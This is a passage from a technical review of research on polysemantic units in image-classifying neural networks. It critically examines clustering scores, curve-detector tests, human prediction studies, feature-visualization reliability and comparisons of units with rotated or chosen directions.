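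Dreyer and colleagues name units 1929 and 1506 together and then describe the two cases, so the table matches each unit to its description on the assumption that both are in the same order. The unit in the last row comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small squares and was trained without category labels, so it isn't a convolutional classifier. The other units pictured in *DUNE* come from the same model. The patches that activate one of them form a single cluster, and those for others form up to eight.

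Peacocks and vans are as unlike each other as the cats and cars of 4e:55, and nobody has proposed anything that lipstick and boars share. Some of the other pairs seem less clearly unrelated. A badger's face has bold light and dark stripes, and so does a sausage with a line of ketchup and a line of mustard. Orcas and printed letters both have sharp borders between black and white. These shared features are guesses based on the labels, but it would be easy to test them with images of a zebra crossing and a chessboard. Dreyer and colleagues call the two kinds of white spots "more related", and unit 1506 may simply detect white spots on a dark background.

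Unit 511 hardly counts as polysemantic, because the extra labels from Describe-and-Dissect mostly describe the same concept in more detail, for example by specifying that the interiors are black and white.

O'Mahony and colleagues also asked eight people, three of them experts, to look at the images for the concepts found from the first eight units. In four questions, everyone picked out the one image that came from a different concept. They also agreed with the suggested labels for four sets of images in 31 of 32 answers (97%). The clusters are evidently coherent, but they may still be related, because people can probably also distinguish related things, such as scuba divers and coral reefs.

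These studies provide little data on how common polysemantic units are. O'Mahony and colleagues found at least some polysemanticity in the majority of the units they analysed, at a threshold that also splits the underwater unit. Dreyer and colleagues reported that clustering made a particularly large difference for "a few hundred" of the 2,048 units in their layer, perhaps 10 to 25%. Of five units drawn at random, they judged two (162 and 1804) to be pure and three (141, 310 and 1657) to be polysemantic, with three meanings in unit 141. Three out of five is compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of the layer. This doesn't contradict the figure of a few hundred, but it gives no reason to treat that figure as an upper limit, especially since a division into two clusters works badly for a unit with three meanings.

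### A single score for each unit

*Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, by Gupta and Kumar, proposes a number, the Polysemanticity Index, to replace such judgements. They applied it to layer3 and layer4 of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller collection with 200 categories. For each unit, they found the 50 positions with the highest activation, cut out the patch around each one and embedded it with CLIP. The index combines three scores.

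The silhouette score $S$ measures how well the embeddings fall into clusters. For an embedding $z$, let $a$ be its average distance from the rest of its own cluster and $b$ its average distance from the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s(z) = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}.$$

If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the silhouette is 0.6. The program tries two to five clusters and keeps the number with the highest average silhouette. A negative average counts as zero.

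The class-alignment score $Q$ measures how closely the clusters match the categories of the photographs. If $y$ is the category of a patch and $l$ its cluster, the score is the normalized mutual information

$$Q = \frac{2\,I(y;l)}{H(y)+H(l)}.$$

Here $H$ is the entropy, which is larger when the patches spread over more categories or clusters, and $I$ is how much knowing a patch's cluster reduces uncertainty about its category. $Q$ is 1 if clusters and categories correspond exactly and 0 if they are independent.

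The text-distinctness score $D$ measures how clearly one can name each cluster. The program averages the embeddings in a cluster and compares the result with 1,602 short texts, made from 267 category names and general concepts in six phrasings each. For cluster $j$ it takes the similarity $s_j^{(1)}$ to the best text minus the similarity $s_j^{(2)}$ to the second best, and averages this gap over the $\hat K$ clusters:

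$$D = \frac{1}{\hat K}\sum_{j=1}^{\hat K}\big(s_j^{(1)} - s_j^{(2)}\big)$$

The three scores have different scales, and all of them can exceed zero by chance. Gupta and Kumar therefore compare each with 20 values from a null model, a version of the data in which the structure in question should be absent. For $S$ they rotate the embeddings at random, for $Q$ they shuffle the cluster labels among the patches, and for $D$ they use unrelated texts or shuffle the texts. If the null values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a raw score $X$ becomes

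$$\hat X = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(X-\mu)/(\sigma+\epsilon)}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score equal to the null average becomes 0.5, and one that is two standard deviations higher becomes 0.88. The index is the product:

$$\mathrm{PSI} = \hat S\cdot\hat Q\cdot\hat D$$

A unit that performs at chance on all three measures scores 0.125, and the maximum is 1. Because the measures are multiplied together, a unit with excellent clusters but no match with categories or texts still scores low.

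Gupta and Kumar use the AUROC to report how well the index separates real units from null data. The AUROC is the chance that a random real unit scores higher than a random null one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

| Score | layer3 | layer4 |
|---|---|---|
| Full index | 0.940 | 0.987 |
| $\hat S$ alone | 0.960 | 1.000 |
| $\hat Q$ alone | 0.890 | 0.934 |
| $\hat D$ alone | 0.820 | 0.874 |

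The paper gives the full index in layer4 as 0.599 in one sentence but as about 0.99 in its introduction, so 0.599 is probably a mistake.

Gupta and Kumar's main finding is that layer4 scores higher than layer3. The median layer4 unit scores above three quarters of layer3 units, and the chance of such a difference arising from sampling is well below one in a million. They conclude that polysemanticity emerges with depth.

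### Whether layer4 is more polysemantic than layer3

The null model used for the silhouette can't be the one the paper describes. That model rotates all of a unit's embeddings together, which leaves every distance between them unchanged, as the paper itself states. The silhouette depends only on distances, so the rotated embeddings have the same clusters and silhouette, apart from small differences when k-means starts from different random points. $\hat S$ should therefore be about 0.5 for every unit, as should the AUROC for $\hat S$ alone. But the paper reports an AUROC of 1.000 for layer4, and states elsewhere that the rotations destroy the geometric structure.

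The program may have rotated each embedding separately. The embeddings would then point in random directions in a 512-dimensional space, where any two are almost perpendicular and almost no clusters form. Nearly any set of real photographs would therefore score above the null, even 50 patches of dog faces. A perfect AUROC fits this explanation. If it is right, $\hat S$ is close to 1 for almost every unit, and the index depends mostly on $\hat Q$ and $\hat D$.

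Neither $Q$ nor $\hat Q$ measures whether the clusters are unrelated to each other. Suppose a unit responds to dogs, and its 50 patches show 25 dogs of each of two breeds. If the clusters match the breeds, $Q$ is 1. Now suppose a unit responds to cats and cars, and its patches come from five categories of cat and five of car, with five patches each. Even if the clusters separate the cats from the cars perfectly, $Q$ is only 0.46. Calibration doesn't correct this, because $\hat Q$ shows how confident one can be that the clusters are related to the categories. Both values of $Q$ are so far above what shuffled labels would give that $\hat Q$ is practically 1 for both units.

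$D$ is supposed to catch such cases, and Gupta and Kumar illustrate this with two units from layer4. The patches of unit 1680 fall into two groups of similar size, one with vertical, column-like structures and the other with foliage or textured backgrounds, and its index is high. Unit 1721 responds to dog faces, with minor groups by pose, and a low $D$ keeps its index down. But the formula for $D$ only measures whether each cluster's best text fits much better than its second best, and never compares the clusters with each other. Two clusters of different breeds would score high if the breeds had clear names, but so would two clusters with the same name. A cluster with a clear name can even score low if its two best texts are the same word in two phrasings.

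Layer4 feeds the final layer, which assigns the categories, so one would expect the patches that activate its units to follow categories more closely than those for layer3, whether or not the units are polysemantic. The high-scoring units in layer3 tend to respond to fur, stripes, latticework or arches, which occur in many categories, while those in layer4 tend to respond to dog faces, car wheels or bird wings. Each of these is a single kind of thing, but the layer4 examples are closer to the categories.

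The choice of patches may add to the difference. Gupta and Kumar made each patch as large as the area of the image that can influence the unit. Given ResNet-50's filter sizes, this area is at least 267 pixels across in layer3 and 427 in layer4, while the photographs are 224 pixels across. A layer4 patch would therefore show almost the whole photograph, wherever in it the unit responds most, whereas a layer3 patch near a corner would show only part of it, which the category label would describe less well. The method also ranks positions instead of photographs, so several of the 50 patches can be nearly identical views of the same photograph, with the same label. This would make clusters tighter and better aligned with categories in both layers.

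The rankings of individual units are also unstable. When Gupta and Kumar repeated the analysis with 40 of the original 50 patches per unit, the rank correlation with the original scores was 0.42. With 10 patches it was 0.21. They call the rankings robust to reasonable changes in the settings in the main text, but write in the caption to the figure with these numbers that the rankings remain sensitive to the number of patches. When they recomputed $D$ for 200 units with a different CLIP text encoder, the new scores had a correlation of 0.21 with the originals. They conclude that semantic distinctness depends on the model that supplies the concepts.

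Noise of this kind would not by itself produce a difference between layers, since each has over a thousand units and random errors largely average out. So layer4 very probably does score higher on this index. It is less clear whether a higher score means more unrelated meanings or just patches that match categories and names better. Settling this would require inspecting random units from both layers, ideally without knowing which layer each came from. The instability is a bigger problem for the index's other proposed use, quickly picking out polysemantic units for closer study, because a list of the top hundred could look quite different with ten fewer patches.

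### Swapping one patch for another

Gupta and Kumar also tested whether the clusters matter to the units by changing photographs. They chose ten units from layer4 with a high index, replaced the patch of a photograph where the unit responded most, and measured the change in activation. They tried five kinds of change:

- With another patch from the same cluster, the activation rose by 0.15 on average, relative to the unit's usual range.
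- With a patch from the unit's other cluster, it fell significantly.
- With a patch from the list of an unrelated unit, it also fell significantly.
- With a same-cluster patch pasted somewhere else in the photograph, the activation at the original place hardly changed.
- With a change to a different region of the photograph, there was no similar rise.

They take this as strong evidence that the clusters cause the activation. The rise with patches from the same cluster supports that, but the fall with patches from the other cluster fits poorly with the claim that these units are polysemantic. Both clusters come from the 50 patches that activate the unit most. In the invented cat-and-car unit, replacing a cat face with a car front leaves the activation at 1. If a real unit responds independently to two unrelated things, a patch from the other cluster should also keep the activation high.

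The activation may have fallen for several reasons. One cluster may excite the unit less than the other, though this can't explain a fall in both directions. The unit may also need the right surroundings, since a unit in layer4 is influenced by nearly the whole image. A wheel pasted into a photograph of a car is still surrounded by a car, but one pasted over a dog's face is surrounded by fur. In that case the experiment mainly shows that patches activate the units more in matching surroundings, and the units could still be polysemantic. It is also possible that the patches in one of the clusters never caused the activation, and that something else in those photographs did.

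Gupta and Kumar say the fall shows that the unit is sensitive to features from one prototype (cluster). Taken literally, that would make the unit selective for whichever subject was already in the photograph. This describes context more than it describes two separate causes.

The control that pastes the patch elsewhere is also weaker than they suggest. They read the lack of change as evidence that the unit is sensitive to the feature's position. However, the original patch was still in place, and they measured the activation there. The same filter applies at every position, so a response to the pasted patch would appear mainly elsewhere in the activation map.

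A simpler experiment would avoid the problem of surroundings. One could paste patches from each cluster onto a plain grey background and check whether both activate the unit, then do the same with patches from unrelated units. If a lipstick alone and a boar alone both activated unit 1929, that would be much stronger evidence of two causes than any arrangement of clusters.

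## Tests of whether the images shown for a unit can be trusted

*Zoom In* set a precedent for showing a unit one thing at a time on a plain background when it tested the curve detectors in mixed3b of InceptionV1 with computer-drawn curves. The test was part of probably the most thorough check on any family of units. Checking these ten units took months rather than the expected week, and the paper concludes that they are not polysemantic.

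### Photographs at every level of activation

The synthetic images for the curve detectors showed curves every time, even when the optimization included a diversity term that favored varied images. This is strong evidence that the detectors don't respond about equally to two different things, such as cats and cars, though they could still respond more weakly to something the images didn't show.

The group therefore examined photographs from across the whole range of values of one of the ten, unit 3b:379. Before the ReLU, the unit's value averages about −200. It is positive in only 11% of cases, and higher values are exponentially rarer. The photographs with the highest values contain curves like those in the synthetic images. Weakly positive values come from curves that are too flat or slightly off-angle, and values near zero come mostly from straight lines. The lowest values come from curves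 more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle.

Many of the top photographs show clocks, so someone who saw only these might take the unit for a clock detector. To find out which features of the photographs the unit responded to, the group calculated how much each unit in mixed3a contributed to its response. Synthetic pictures of these contributions showed curves.

One member of the group then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly they activated the unit. The sample had a fixed number of images from each band of activation, and there were four labels:

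- A curve has roughly the preferred angle and crosses most of the image.
- An imperfect curve is similar but has a clear defect, such as a corner in the arc.
- An unrelated image has no curve.
- An opposing curve is more than 45 degrees off.

The labels matched the activations well, and strong activations came almost entirely from curves. But a sample with equal numbers from each band greatly over-represents strong activations, which are rare. The group corrected for this by looking at how much each level of activation $a$ adds to the unit's average output,

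$$\mathbb{E}[a] = \sum_a a\,p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is how often that level occurs. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output.

The group attributes the other 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activate the unit by mistake. In many images without a curve label, the pictures of contributions revealed faint curves. The labeller had found these hard to judge because, after hundreds of curves, he had begun to see afterimages. This explanation is plausible, but the check is not fully independent. The pictures are made from patterns that units in mixed3a prefer, and the main inputs to a curve detector are simpler curve and line detectors, so the pictures might look curved whatever the photograph shows. Another check would be to sort the unrelated images by subject and see whether any subject recurs.

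The distribution of activations also shows how little of a unit's output its top images cover. If positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean $m$, those above a threshold $t$ contribute the share

$$\left(1+\frac{t}{m}\right)e^{-t/m}$$

of the total. For 3b:379, the top 0.5% of all responses make up about one in 22 of the positive ones, which gives a share of about 19%. A description based on the top 0.5%, as in the first survey of 128 units, would leave out the other 81%.

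### Drawn curves, rotation and weights

The group used drawn curves to change one property at a time. The most effective curves raised a curve detector's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Colour and filling had little effect, and the units responded to curves with a wide range of radii. They also responded partially to straight edges, which one can think of as curves with an infinite radius.

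A harder test used angles to check whether the units respond to curves or to any shape in the right orientation, in which case a sharp corner should excite them as strongly as a curve. Corners excited the units mainly when one side lay along the preferred curve, and the response grew as the corner became rounder. However, the units were less dependable than these results suggest, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

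Drawn curves can reveal responses that top photographs would probably miss. The curve detectors in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves turned by 180 degrees, whereas those in mixed3b do not. But drawn curves alone might suggest that unit 406 of mixed4a detects three separate features, because it responds to upward-facing curves and to curves at two other angles. Photographs show that the unit responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so it is better described as a detector of tilted circles.

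Rotating photographs shifted the response from one curve detector to the next. However, the family has two large gaps in its range of angles, which double-curve units help to fill. In 2024, *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reported more curve detectors in these gaps, found with sparse autoencoders. The finding extends the family, but it doesn't suggest that the original ten detectors respond to anything besides curves.

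According to Olah and colleagues, a curve detector has positive weights from simpler curve detectors of similar orientation, arranged along the curve, and curves in the opposite orientation inhibit it. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built artificial curve detectors by hand on these principles. The artificial detectors' responses to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations approximated those of the trained units, which supports this explanation of how the units detect curves. But the comparison used only curves, so it can't rule out that the trained units also respond to something else through the many small weights that nobody has explained.

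Olah and colleagues say the tests do not rule out other stimuli that activate the units, but that any such stimuli must be rare or have weaker effects.

### The same tests for 4e:55

The 2017 and 2020 articles report only synthetic images for the cat-and-car unit and the photographs that activate it most. The last column of the table shows how each test could be applied to this unit.

| Test | Published for 4e:55 in those articles | What it could show |
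|---|---|---|
| Synthetic images | yes, with and without the diversity term | which details excite the unit |
| Top photographs | yes, a selection | whether real cats and cars excite it |
| Hand-labelled photographs at all activation levels | no | how much of its output comes from cats, cars and other things |
| Drawn stimuli | no | whether two round shapes side by side are enough |
| Rotated photographs | no | whether cats and cars lose their effect at different angles |
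| Incoming weights | no | whether parts of cats and parts of cars come from different inputs |
| Use by later units | no | whether later units separate the cats from the cars |
| Hand-set weights | no | whether cat and car inputs are enough to reproduce the unit |

The shorter list is less of a problem here because showing that a unit is polysemantic only requires finding two causes and ruling out a common property. Showing that a unit is pure would require ruling out every other cause, including weak ones. Photographs already show that cats and cars both excite 4e:55, so the missing tests matter mainly for ruling out a common property and for finding out whether the unit has a fourth or fifth meaning at lower activations.

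### Whether people can predict a unit's response

If an image explains a unit, it should help people predict how the unit responds to new photographs. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this for InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. In the main version, participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it least. These reference images were either all synthetic, made with the 2017 method, or all photographs. Participants then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

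| Experiment | Participants | Units in total | Reference images per trial | Correct with synthetic images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 10 | 45 | nine strongest, nine weakest | 82% | 92% |
| II | 23 | 80 | nine strongest, nine weakest | 72% | 91% |
| II | 23 | 80 | one strongest | about 65% | 73% |

Synthetic images were useful, but photographs were better. In the first experiment, participants also answered correctly almost four seconds faster with photographs. In the second experiment, experts did no better than lay people. 36 of the 45 units in the first experiment and all 80 in the second were drawn at random, so the result doesn't depend on a choice of convenient units. Neither experiment included 4e:55 in its main trials.

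Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the purpose of explaining a unit is to understand how it behaves on natural images. They also found that synthetic images activated the units about ten times as strongly as photographs did. When they stopped the optimizer at the activation level that photographs reach, the synthetic images contained almost nothing recognizable. Recognizable content therefore appears in these images only at activations far outside the unit's usual range.

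This experiment isn't a good test for polysemanticity, however. Suppose 70% of the photographs that strongly activate a unit show cats and 30% show cars, and the reference images show only cats. A participant who recognizes every cat and guesses on the cars will be right in

$$0.7 + 0.3\times 0.5 = 85\%$$

of trials, and may never learn about the cars. The strongly activating test photographs also ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000, so the experiments don't cover weaker responses at all.

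Borowski and colleagues thought the difficult units' reference images were hard to use partly because they were so diverse, as one would expect for polysemantic units. For one unit, only four of ten participants answered correctly with synthetic images, but nine did with photographs. The reverse was true for another unit. Neither kind of image is the better guide for every unit, though with ten answers per unit, some of these differences may be due to chance.

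### Whether synthetic images work like photographs

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that a unit's synthetic image can have nothing to do with its response to photographs. They did this by modifying trained networks. In InceptionV1, they made the synthetic images for output units show unrelated pictures, such as the Mona Lisa. A related modification swapped the images for a whole layer and reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units in one layer produce nearly the same image without any loss of accuracy. The modifications work because synthetic images differ so much from photographs that a network can treat the two differently.

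Nobody had tampered with the networks in which researchers found polysemantic units, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary InceptionV1. They used the output units, whose categories are known. For each layer, they measured how similarly two images activate it, using Spearman's correlation, which compares the rank order of the activations. They put the result on a scale with two reference points:

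$$s = \frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same category, $\rho_{\text{different}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of different categories, and $\rho_{\text{synthetic}}$ is the correlation between a category's synthetic images and its photographs. For example, $s$ is 1 if a synthetic image of a cat activates a layer just as a photograph of a cat does, and 0 if the activations it produces are no more similar to those from a cat photograph than the activations from a pizza photograph are.

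$s$ was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how the network processes natural images. They also found that unfamiliar images do not necessarily give such low scores. Even in a collection of photographs with none of ImageNet's categories, photographs of the same kind activated most layers much more similarly than synthetic images and photographs did.

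The low score may exaggerate the difference somewhat. The comparison treats every position in an activation map as a separate value, so an eye in the top left corner doesn't match an eye in the centre. Synthetic images often repeat fragments across the whole picture, which would lower the correlation even if the same units responded. Averaging each map before comparing them would show how much this matters. The test also covered only ten categories and only output units, so it doesn't directly measure how well synthetic images work for a unit in a middle layer, such as 4e:55.

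Görgün and colleagues' *VITAL* (2025) matches synthetic images to the activations of real patches. It can be read as a response to this problem, but its user study doesn't show whether the network processes the images like photographs. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running their test on any new visualization method.

### What the strongest image leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a mathematical limit. Suppose someone knows exactly which images give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are. For any other image, a guess halfway between the two values can't be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no rule can guarantee anything better. For every rule $D$ and every unit $f$, there is another possible unit $f'$ with the same two extreme images and values, for which

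$$\max_x \lvert f'(x)-D(x)\rvert \;\ge\; \frac{f'_{\max}-f'_{\min}}{2}.$$

This holds for neural networks in general, and a similar argument applies to lists of top photographs.

Two invented units show what this means for a mixed picture. One has the activation $\max(0,\,2c+2r-1)$ and the other $\max(0,\,3c+3r-3)$, where $c$ is again the signal for a cat face and $r$ the signal for a car front:

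| Image | Unit with two causes | Unit that needs both |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| cat face alone | 1 | 0 |
| car front alone | 1 | 0 |
| both together | 3 | 3 |

Both units have the same strongest image, a cat with a car. Only the first is polysemantic, as the second detects a combination.

A clean picture can be just as ambiguous. Suppose $c$ and $r$ measure how much of a cat face and a car front an image shows, and the image only has room for one subject, so $c+r$ can't exceed 1. The units $\max(0,\,3c-1)$ and $\max(0,\,3c+2r-1)$ both reach their maximum of 2 for a cat face, so optimizing for activation alone would produce the same cat for both. But a car front gives 0 in the first unit and 1 in the second. Adding the diversity term might make the car appear, if its weight is large enough to make up for the lower activation.

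The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that trained units often behave this way. Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted responses well above chance, so synthetic images are evidently informative about many units. Geirhos and colleagues consider this consistent with the theorem, because people's guesses can be right about the units that training happens to produce. But nobody knows in advance which units people will guess correctly.

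The synthetic image of a yellow dog with a bathtub, from unit 461 of an AlexNet-type network, may be an artefact of the optimization. To show that the unit has two causes, photographs of dogs and photographs of bathtubs would each have to activate it. For 4e:55, the argument against a shared property is the vulnerable part of the evidence, because it relies on details in the synthetic images, such as whiskers and bodywork. If those images excite the unit in a different way from photographs, such details may not be what matters in a photograph. A unit whose synthetic images show a single subject may still have a second cause, so counting every such unit as pure would overstate the number of pure units.

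Geirhos and colleagues advise using synthetic images to explore what a unit does but not to confirm it, and always combining them with other methods, including photographs. They note that photographs can also mislead, because someone with access to a network can manipulate which ones appear as a unit's top images.

### The choice of photographs

Top photographs can mislead even without manipulation. Unit 4e:55 would look like a detector for cats and similar animals in a collection without cars, and like a car detector in a collection of street scenes without animals. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested how the choice of collection affects Network Dissection by comparing the labels it produced with ADE20k and Pascal. Of the 123 units that responded strongly with either collection, 69 (56%) got very different labels.

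The study concluded that polysemanticity, with each collection revealing a different meaning of the same unit, did not explain the changes of label. Only 7 of the 69 units had an IoU above 0.04 with both labels. That threshold could easily miss a weaker but real second response, since even the best single concepts in Mu and Andreas's survey scored only slightly higher on average. Still, the result suggests that a change of label often has another explanation. The unit may respond to a pattern that has no label in either collection, such as vertical rails, and each collection may contain different objects with that pattern.

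A narrow collection of images can also make a pure unit look polysemantic. If clocks and bananas were the only strongly curved objects in the collection, the top photographs for a curve detector would show those two objects, which seem as unrelated as cats and cars. Adding wheels, plates and arches would make the shared curvature much easier to see.

Drawn stimuli avoid this dependence on an image collection, but someone has to guess what to draw. That was easy for curves but is much harder for a pair like lipstick and boars. In such cases, it is more practical to repeat the search for top images in several very different collections.

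## Units compared with other directions, and networks with one another

A unit is only one of many directions in its layer. One can rank photographs along any direction $v$ and collect the top images, just as one would for a unit. The response to image $x$ is then

$$v\cdot f(x) = \sum_k v_k\, f_k(x),$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the activation of unit $k$. For a single unit, one weight $v_k$ is 1 and all the others are 0. If random weights gave equally meaningful responses, there would be no reason to expect single units to be pure, and 4e:55 would hardly need an explanation.

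### Random directions

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that random directions were just as meaningful as units. They compared the two in a convolutional network for MNIST handwritten digits, and then in AlexNet. For each unit or direction, they looked at the images outside the training set that produced the highest responses. The digits for one MNIST unit shared a round stroke at the bottom, and those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the images for each unit or direction also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in individual units.

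They judged the images by eye and didn't count how many units or directions looked meaningful. Some of their descriptions also join two features with "or", which makes them loose enough to fit almost any row of digits. For example, they describe one unit as responding to "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as responding to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one.

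A direction can also easily have similar top images. Suppose a layer gives nearly the same activations to every image of the same digit, so that the images form ten tight groups. Along any direction, one group has the highest response, and with about a thousand test images per digit, it fills the whole list of top images. Every direction in such a layer would look meaningful, even if another digit's response were almost as high.

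### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used their concept labels for a stricter comparison. They rotated a layer's axes, replacing all its units with new directions at right angles to one another. A rotation loses no information, but it can turn pure units into polysemantic ones. In the earlier example of two units that each mix dogs and cars, the directions for dogs and cars are at 45 degrees to the units' axes. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each subject its own axis, and rotating them back would mix the two again.

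The experiment used conv5, a 256-unit layer of an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of photographs in 205 scene categories. After a random rotation, each new direction combines all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16. Bau and colleagues matched each unit or direction to its best-fitting concept, kept the matches with an IoU above 0.04, and counted the distinct concepts. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. With partial rotations, the number fell as the rotation increased.

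*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* repeats the rotation experiment ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes (Places365) and one on ImageNet. The number of concepts matched by units fell in both, and fell further in the scene network, which started with more. The paper also tests whether a network can learn from a rotated layer. Retraining the layers above conv5 raised accuracy from 50.3% to 51.9% without rotation and to 51.7% with it. A network can therefore classify scenes almost equally well with or without units that match concepts.

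This result suggests that training favours the axes of the units. The likely reason is the ReLU, which acts on each unit separately and so treats these axes differently from all others. Bau and colleagues also found far fewer concepts in an AlexNet with batch normalization than in one without, although the normalized network was slightly more accurate (50.5% against 50.0%). They conjecture that rescaling the activations makes it easier for training to rotate the axes, but ResNets, which also use batch normalization, had the most concepts of all the networks they compared.

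The two experiments gave conflicting results mainly because they measured different things. The top images show only the strongest responses, while the IoU also counts how much of a concept a direction misses. In the longer paper, one rotated direction had very consistent top images of heads and would have seemed as good as a unit judged by those alone, but its IoU over the whole collection was lower.

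*Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units, and describes this as broadly consistent with both results. It fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw, but not their conclusion that random directions and units are equally interpretable. The article gives no numbers, and the random directions it shows were picked by hand because they were interpretable.

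The experiment shows that units match single concepts better than random mixtures of units do, which is a fairly easy standard to meet. The 80% drop doesn't show that each original unit responded to only one concept, since a unit with a single label can also respond to something else.

### Directions chosen to be interpretable

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, compared units with directions that they had chosen to suit the data. They scored each direction $u$ by how similar its five top images $x_1,\dots,x_5$ are to one another:

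$$\mathrm{II}(u) \propto \sum_{j=1}^{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} \mathrm{sim}(x_j, x_k)$$

The similarity measure, LPIPS, compares the activations that two images produce in a separate network. To check it, Klindt and colleagues had a program use LPIPS to repeat an experiment in which people predicted which images activate a unit. For the first two stages of a ResNet-50, the program's choices agreed moderately well with people's (AUROC up to 0.71). Agreement was worse for later stages, so the researchers limited their main analysis to layer1 of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

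They grouped the images by their activations with k-means and used the centre of each cluster as a direction. These directions scored higher than the layer's 256 units, whether there were 128, 256 or 512 clusters. They also scored higher than directions from several other methods, including PCA and a sparse autoencoder, and even higher than the better half of the units.

The comparison somewhat favours k-means, which groups images with similar activations, so the top images along its directions are likely to resemble one another. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between units and clusters in untrained networks, so the gap in a trained network need not come from learning. The advantage was largest when they judged similarity by average colour and smallest when they judged it by category. In a layer this early, the top images for an "interpretable" direction may often have the same colours.

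They also tested whether adding two units gives a clearer response than either unit alone. Take one unit that responds to cats and cars, and another that responds to cats and flowers:

| Image | First unit | Second unit | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| car | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| flower | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top images for the sum would show only cats. In the real layer, the sum scored lower than the better of the two units for many pairs, but higher for a good fraction. The least interpretable units gained the most from their best partner, as one would expect if polysemantic units share their features with other units. But 256 units form 32,640 pairs, and a score based on five images will rise for some of them by chance.

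Units are therefore better than random directions, but probably not the best directions. Black and colleagues cite polysemantic units as one of the main reasons to treat directions, rather than units, as the basic parts of a network. Finding the right directions is a separate problem. The images that activate a direction most strongly may resemble one another even if the network never uses that direction.

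### Counting concepts in different networks

Bau and colleagues also compared the last convolutional layers of several networks. The longer paper ranks ResNet first by number of distinct concepts, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help identify it.

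But the number of concepts depends on the number of units. The ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and AlexNet's has 256, so the ResNet has eight times as many chances to match a concept. VGG ranks first in concepts per unit, according to the longer paper. Neither ranking shows which network has the most polysemantic units, because each unit gets only one label.

Bau and colleagues widened conv5 of an AlexNet from 256 to 768 units. The wider layer matched many more concepts, while accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. Widening it to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few further concepts. These results are consistent with the idea that units respond to several features when a layer has too few units, but the evidence is weak because the wider network also lacked the fully connected layers, and nobody checked whether its units were less polysemantic.

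The comparison revealed two more units that respond to more than one kind of stimulus, both in layer 4e of a GoogLeNet trained on Places365. This network has different weights from the one that contains 4e:55. Unit 225 responds to horses and dogs, and unit 759 to white ellipsoids and jets. Bau and colleagues describe both as generalizations, which seems right, since horses and dogs are both four-legged animals and the body of a jet is often white and rounded.

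Retraining a network for a new task gives another view of what a unit's labels have in common. In the longer paper, an AlexNet trained on ImageNet learned to classify scenes instead. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed it. One unit went from white dogs to waterfalls. The paper sorts the changes by what the old and new concepts share:

| What the old and new concepts share | Units |
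|---|---|
| shape | 47 |
| texture | 31 |
| colour | 18 |
| type of object | 13 |
| nothing clear | 8 |

Only 13 of the 117 units moved to a similar type of object, but 109 kept some visible similarity. So a unit whose labels are as different as "dog" and "waterfall" may have responded to something like white, streaky texture all along. However, people identified these similarities after seeing the images, so they may not be what the units respond to.

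### Nine networks and one human task

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether the units of larger and newer networks are easier to understand. One reason to expect this is that a larger network has more units to spare and might not need to store several features in each. They chose nine models so that they could compare several design choices:

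| What differs | Models |
|---|---|
| depth and width | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| type of building block | ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B |
| training data, about 1 million or 400 million images | ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50; ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B |
| training to resist manipulated images | ResNet-50 and Robust ResNet-50 |

Seven of the nine networks are convolutional, and the two ViTs are transformers. GoogLeNet is the smallest, with 6.8 million parameters, and ConvNeXt-B has 89 million.

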